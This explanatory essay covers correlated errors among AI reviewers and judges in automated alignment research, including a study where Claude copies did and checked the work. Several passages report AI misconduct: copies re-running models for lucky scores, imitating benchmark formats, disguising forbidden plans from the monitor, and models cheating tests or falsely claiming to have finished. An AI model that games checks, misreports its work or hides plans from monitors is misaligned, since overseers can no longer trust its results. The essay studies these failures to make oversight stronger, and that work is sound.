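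κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two reviewers in the example both catch or both miss a flaw 91% of the time. Independent reviewers of the same accuracy would do so 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the full measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

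Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84, partly because the more similar models were also more accurate. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

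Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen even when a judge has no preference for its own developer's models. A judge that would get a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it, and will mark the correct answer as wrong. Judges therefore overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones. This is a problem for a laboratory that uses its current model to check the next one.

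The overlap also seems to grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied more than 100 open-weight models and found that the more capable a model was, the more its mistakes resembled those of other developers' models.

A laboratory could try to choose reviewers that are likely to fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a way to predict this from ordinary text. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, then compressed the answers separately and in pairs. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and xy is both answers joined together, the distance between them is

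(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two answers each compress to 100 bytes and together compress to 160, the distance is 0.6. If the second answer repeats the first, the two together compress to barely more than 100 bytes and the distance is close to 0. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with each answer's bytes shuffled, to remove the part of the distance that comes only from which characters a model uses.

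Models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The rank correlation was −0.22 after adjusting for capability and for how similar the answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, though clearly different from zero on only four. Excess shared failure, measured on a scale like κ, fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. Most studies of generated ideas measure differences in meaning, but these did not clearly predict shared failure when Tieman and Markou adjusted only for capability.

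A correlation of −0.22 is too weak for choosing a reviewer confidently, but the measure needs no test answers and could help narrow the list of candidates. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing distant models makes a group of reviewers more reliable.

### When the reviewers discuss the work

Reviewers lose more independence if they read one another's comments before reaching a verdict. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied panels of agents that ran on one model but had different roles. Each panel worked for five rounds, and after each round its members received an update, such as the others' comments or a revised program. There were three tasks:

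- **Code.** One agent wrote programs for 280 security-sensitive tasks, and four reviewers rated whether each program was ready to use.
- **Hiring.** Four evaluators rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The 200 pairs each came in 40 versions that suggested different genders and ethnicities.
- **Peer review.** Three reviewers rated 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, another agent summarized the discussion, and a fifth replied as the author.

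Ganesh and colleagues measured three trends in the reviewers' scores. Conformity means the variance falls from one round to the next. Polarization means the average moves closer to either end of the scale. Inertia means the average changes less each round than in the round before. Suppose four reviewers score a program 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, and then 4, 4, 4 and 5 in the next round. The variance falls from 1.25 to 0.19 and the average rises from 3.5 to 4.25, so the panel shows conformity and polarization. If the average in the third round is 4.5, the panel also shows inertia.

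All three trends appeared in all three tasks. In most cases, the variance fell to half its starting value or less, and the last change in the average was less than about a fifth of the first. A panel that exchanges good evidence and reaches the right answer would produce the same trends, so they alone don't show that anything went wrong.

The individual task results are better evidence of harm. Discussion cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but some kinds of flaw became more common in the programs that reviewers considered ready to use. Many of these flaws were the same whichever model the panel ran on. In hiring, Ganesh and colleagues gave one evaluator biased instructions for two rounds. The others picked up the bias and kept it after the instructions were removed. In peer review, the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated research areas widened, and the same areas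 scored low with every model. If copies reviewed research proposals this way, an unpopular field might get the same poor verdict from every panel.

Ganesh and colleagues ran each panel ten times with new random seeds. The scores varied a little, but the same failures recurred. The researchers also tried panels that mixed models from different developers and found no noticeable benefit. Those tests used only open-weight models, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, so other combinations might do better. The agents also talked to one another in every test, whereas a laboratory could preserve more independence by recording each reviewer's verdict before any discussion.

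### Who checked whom in the August study

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues used Claude for most of the work on ten alignment failures, including much of the checking.

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Surveying the literature | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Proposing methods and writing code | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Approving the code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Conducting and judging the Petri audits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
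| Looking for cheating afterwards | Claude Sonnet 5, then Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Scoring the safety benchmarks | Fixed rules, a specialized detector or a language model, depending on the benchmark |
| Testing knowledge, math and instruction-following | Fixed rules |
| Keeping the held-out test data from the copies | The operating system's file permissions |
| Validating the benchmarks before use | People, who read about 25 examples and 25 responses for each |

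The last three checks and the benchmark scores computed by fixed rules did not depend on Claude's judgment. Chen and colleagues don't name the language model that graded free-form answers on some benchmarks, so it is unclear whether those scores were independent of Claude. The other checks all relied on Claude. They used three versions, which may miss different problems, but nobody has measured how much their errors overlap.

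To search for cheating, Sonnet 5 read the record of each attempt in chunks and rated how suspicious it was, and Opus 4.8 then read the suspicious records in full. They confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the copy re-ran the same model to try to get a higher score by luck. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one category). Only the re-runs ever worked, and none of the 39 was a method the study reported as its best.

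The 2.4% is the share of methods in which Claude recognized cheating. If the monitors missed half the cases, there would be 78 in total. The copies also made detection easier by writing down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues say the copies were not trying hard to avoid being caught. The greater danger is a shortcut that neither the copy nor the monitors regard as cheating, because the record would then contain nothing suspicious.

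Tests on other benchmarks showed that one method did not generalize, without anyone having to read the method. Chen and colleagues had one team improve a model's score on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take over a model. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not optimized for, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. In the main experiment, where teams had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once, the leading method for every failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark the copies had never seen.

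A check can be independent of Claude and still be weak. A method would usually pass the tests of general ability unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but together they suggest a real decline that the test was too small to detect.

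Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet raised the model's Petri score to 65% in about 60 hours. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The search optimized the Petri score directly instead of the public benchmarks. If Claude also judged the Petri audits, as it did in the main experiment, then one model family did the research, was its subject and graded the result. The winning training data came from simple templates and public datasets, which at least limits the risk of one model passing hidden traits to another, as in subliminal learning.

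### Research that nobody can score reliably

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could mislead a laboratory even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. They distinguish crisp tasks, whose results experts can verify, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Proving a theorem is a crisp task. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, but they are dangerous when human judgment about them is systematically wrong.

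Alignment research has at least two important tasks of this kind. One is judging what a test result implies about a model's behaviour after release, since nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. The other is combining many results into one estimate of the risk.

Their main example of the second task involves ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% before the papers, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is not scheming. If the results are independent, the odds against scheming become 3¹⁰ to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 1 in 59,000. But if all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how models work, there may be a 20% chance that this assumption is wrong. If it is wrong, the papers provide no evidence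 and the chance of scheming is still 50%. The overall chance of scheming is then at least 10%, even if each paper reported its own experiment correctly.

Teams of people can share a wrong assumption too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, partly because agents that share weights and training data are likely to share more assumptions. Training also rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents can produce far more work than people can review, and some of their mistakes may be unlike any a person would make. Current models misreport results on hard tasks. When a programming task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

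In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But in alignment, a laboratory may discover its mistake only after it has released the model.

Chen and colleagues reply that their own work avoids the danger because it judges methods by an objective benchmark rather than by flawed human judgment. This works for establishing whether a method raised a score. But people still had to choose the benchmarks and interpret what the scores mean for a model in use, and the prompt-injection test shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark, and in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* they accept that their results may not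 carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

The two positions are mostly compatible. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which agents improve a score that people have chosen, and people still make most of the difficult judgments. They expect the danger to increase when agents design the measures themselves, because a hidden flaw in a measure would affect all the research that relies on it. As agents design more of the measures, the benchmark reply applies to less of the work.

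They see two ways to train agents for tasks that people can't judge well. One is to train them on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, but this is hard to confirm without a way to judge the real task. The other is to divide a hard question into parts that people can judge, for example by having two AIs debate it. Existing versions of this approach lack a method for recombining parts whose uncertainties are correlated, so they would not solve the problem of the ten papers.

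### Making the checks more independent

In the earlier example, once two copies have checked something, the next reviewer's independence matters much more than skill. Two copies together miss 5.5% of flaws, and a third copy lowers this only to 5.05%. A fully independent reviewer who missed half of all flaws would lower it to 2.75%.

Other model families provide only some of that independence, and the accurate models a laboratory would most want to use tend to provide less of it. A second family is still worth trying because it takes little effort. For example, a different family could judge the same Petri transcripts, and people could examine the cases where its verdict differs from Claude's.

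People's blind spots are likely to differ more from Claude's. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for. Copies might all overlook this, while a person could notice it immediately. But having people read all 1,601 methods would cost about $240,000, if each took an hour and the readers earned the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. Reading a random sample of 100 would cost $15,000. If the readers found no serious flaw in the sample, the laboratory could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the methods had a serious flaw that the readers would notice, but it would learn nothing about flaws that people can't see.

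Held-out tests don't depend on a reviewer noticing problems, but they lose some of their value once a laboratory uses them to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. The Petri audit was the only test that played no part in that choice, and Claude judged it. A second held-out benchmark, scored by fixed rules and used only once at the end, would have given the study a final check that didn't rely on Claude.

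None of these remedies measures how many flaws a laboratory's reviewers all miss, but the laboratory could measure this by planting flaws itself. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Suppose a laboratory plants 200 flaws and each of three reviewers misses 20. If their misses were independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all three would be about 0.2. If all three miss the same ten, their errors are strongly correlated, and the laboratory can replace one of the reviewers and run the test again.

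The result will be too optimistic if Claude plants the flaws, because its copies are probably better at finding mistakes Claude can think of than mistakes it doesn't recognize. People or another model family could plant some of them. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing agents on real research completed after the agents' training data ends, when people know the answers but the agents don't. Real mistakes from such projects would be a harder test than planted ones, though a laboratory would have fewer of them.
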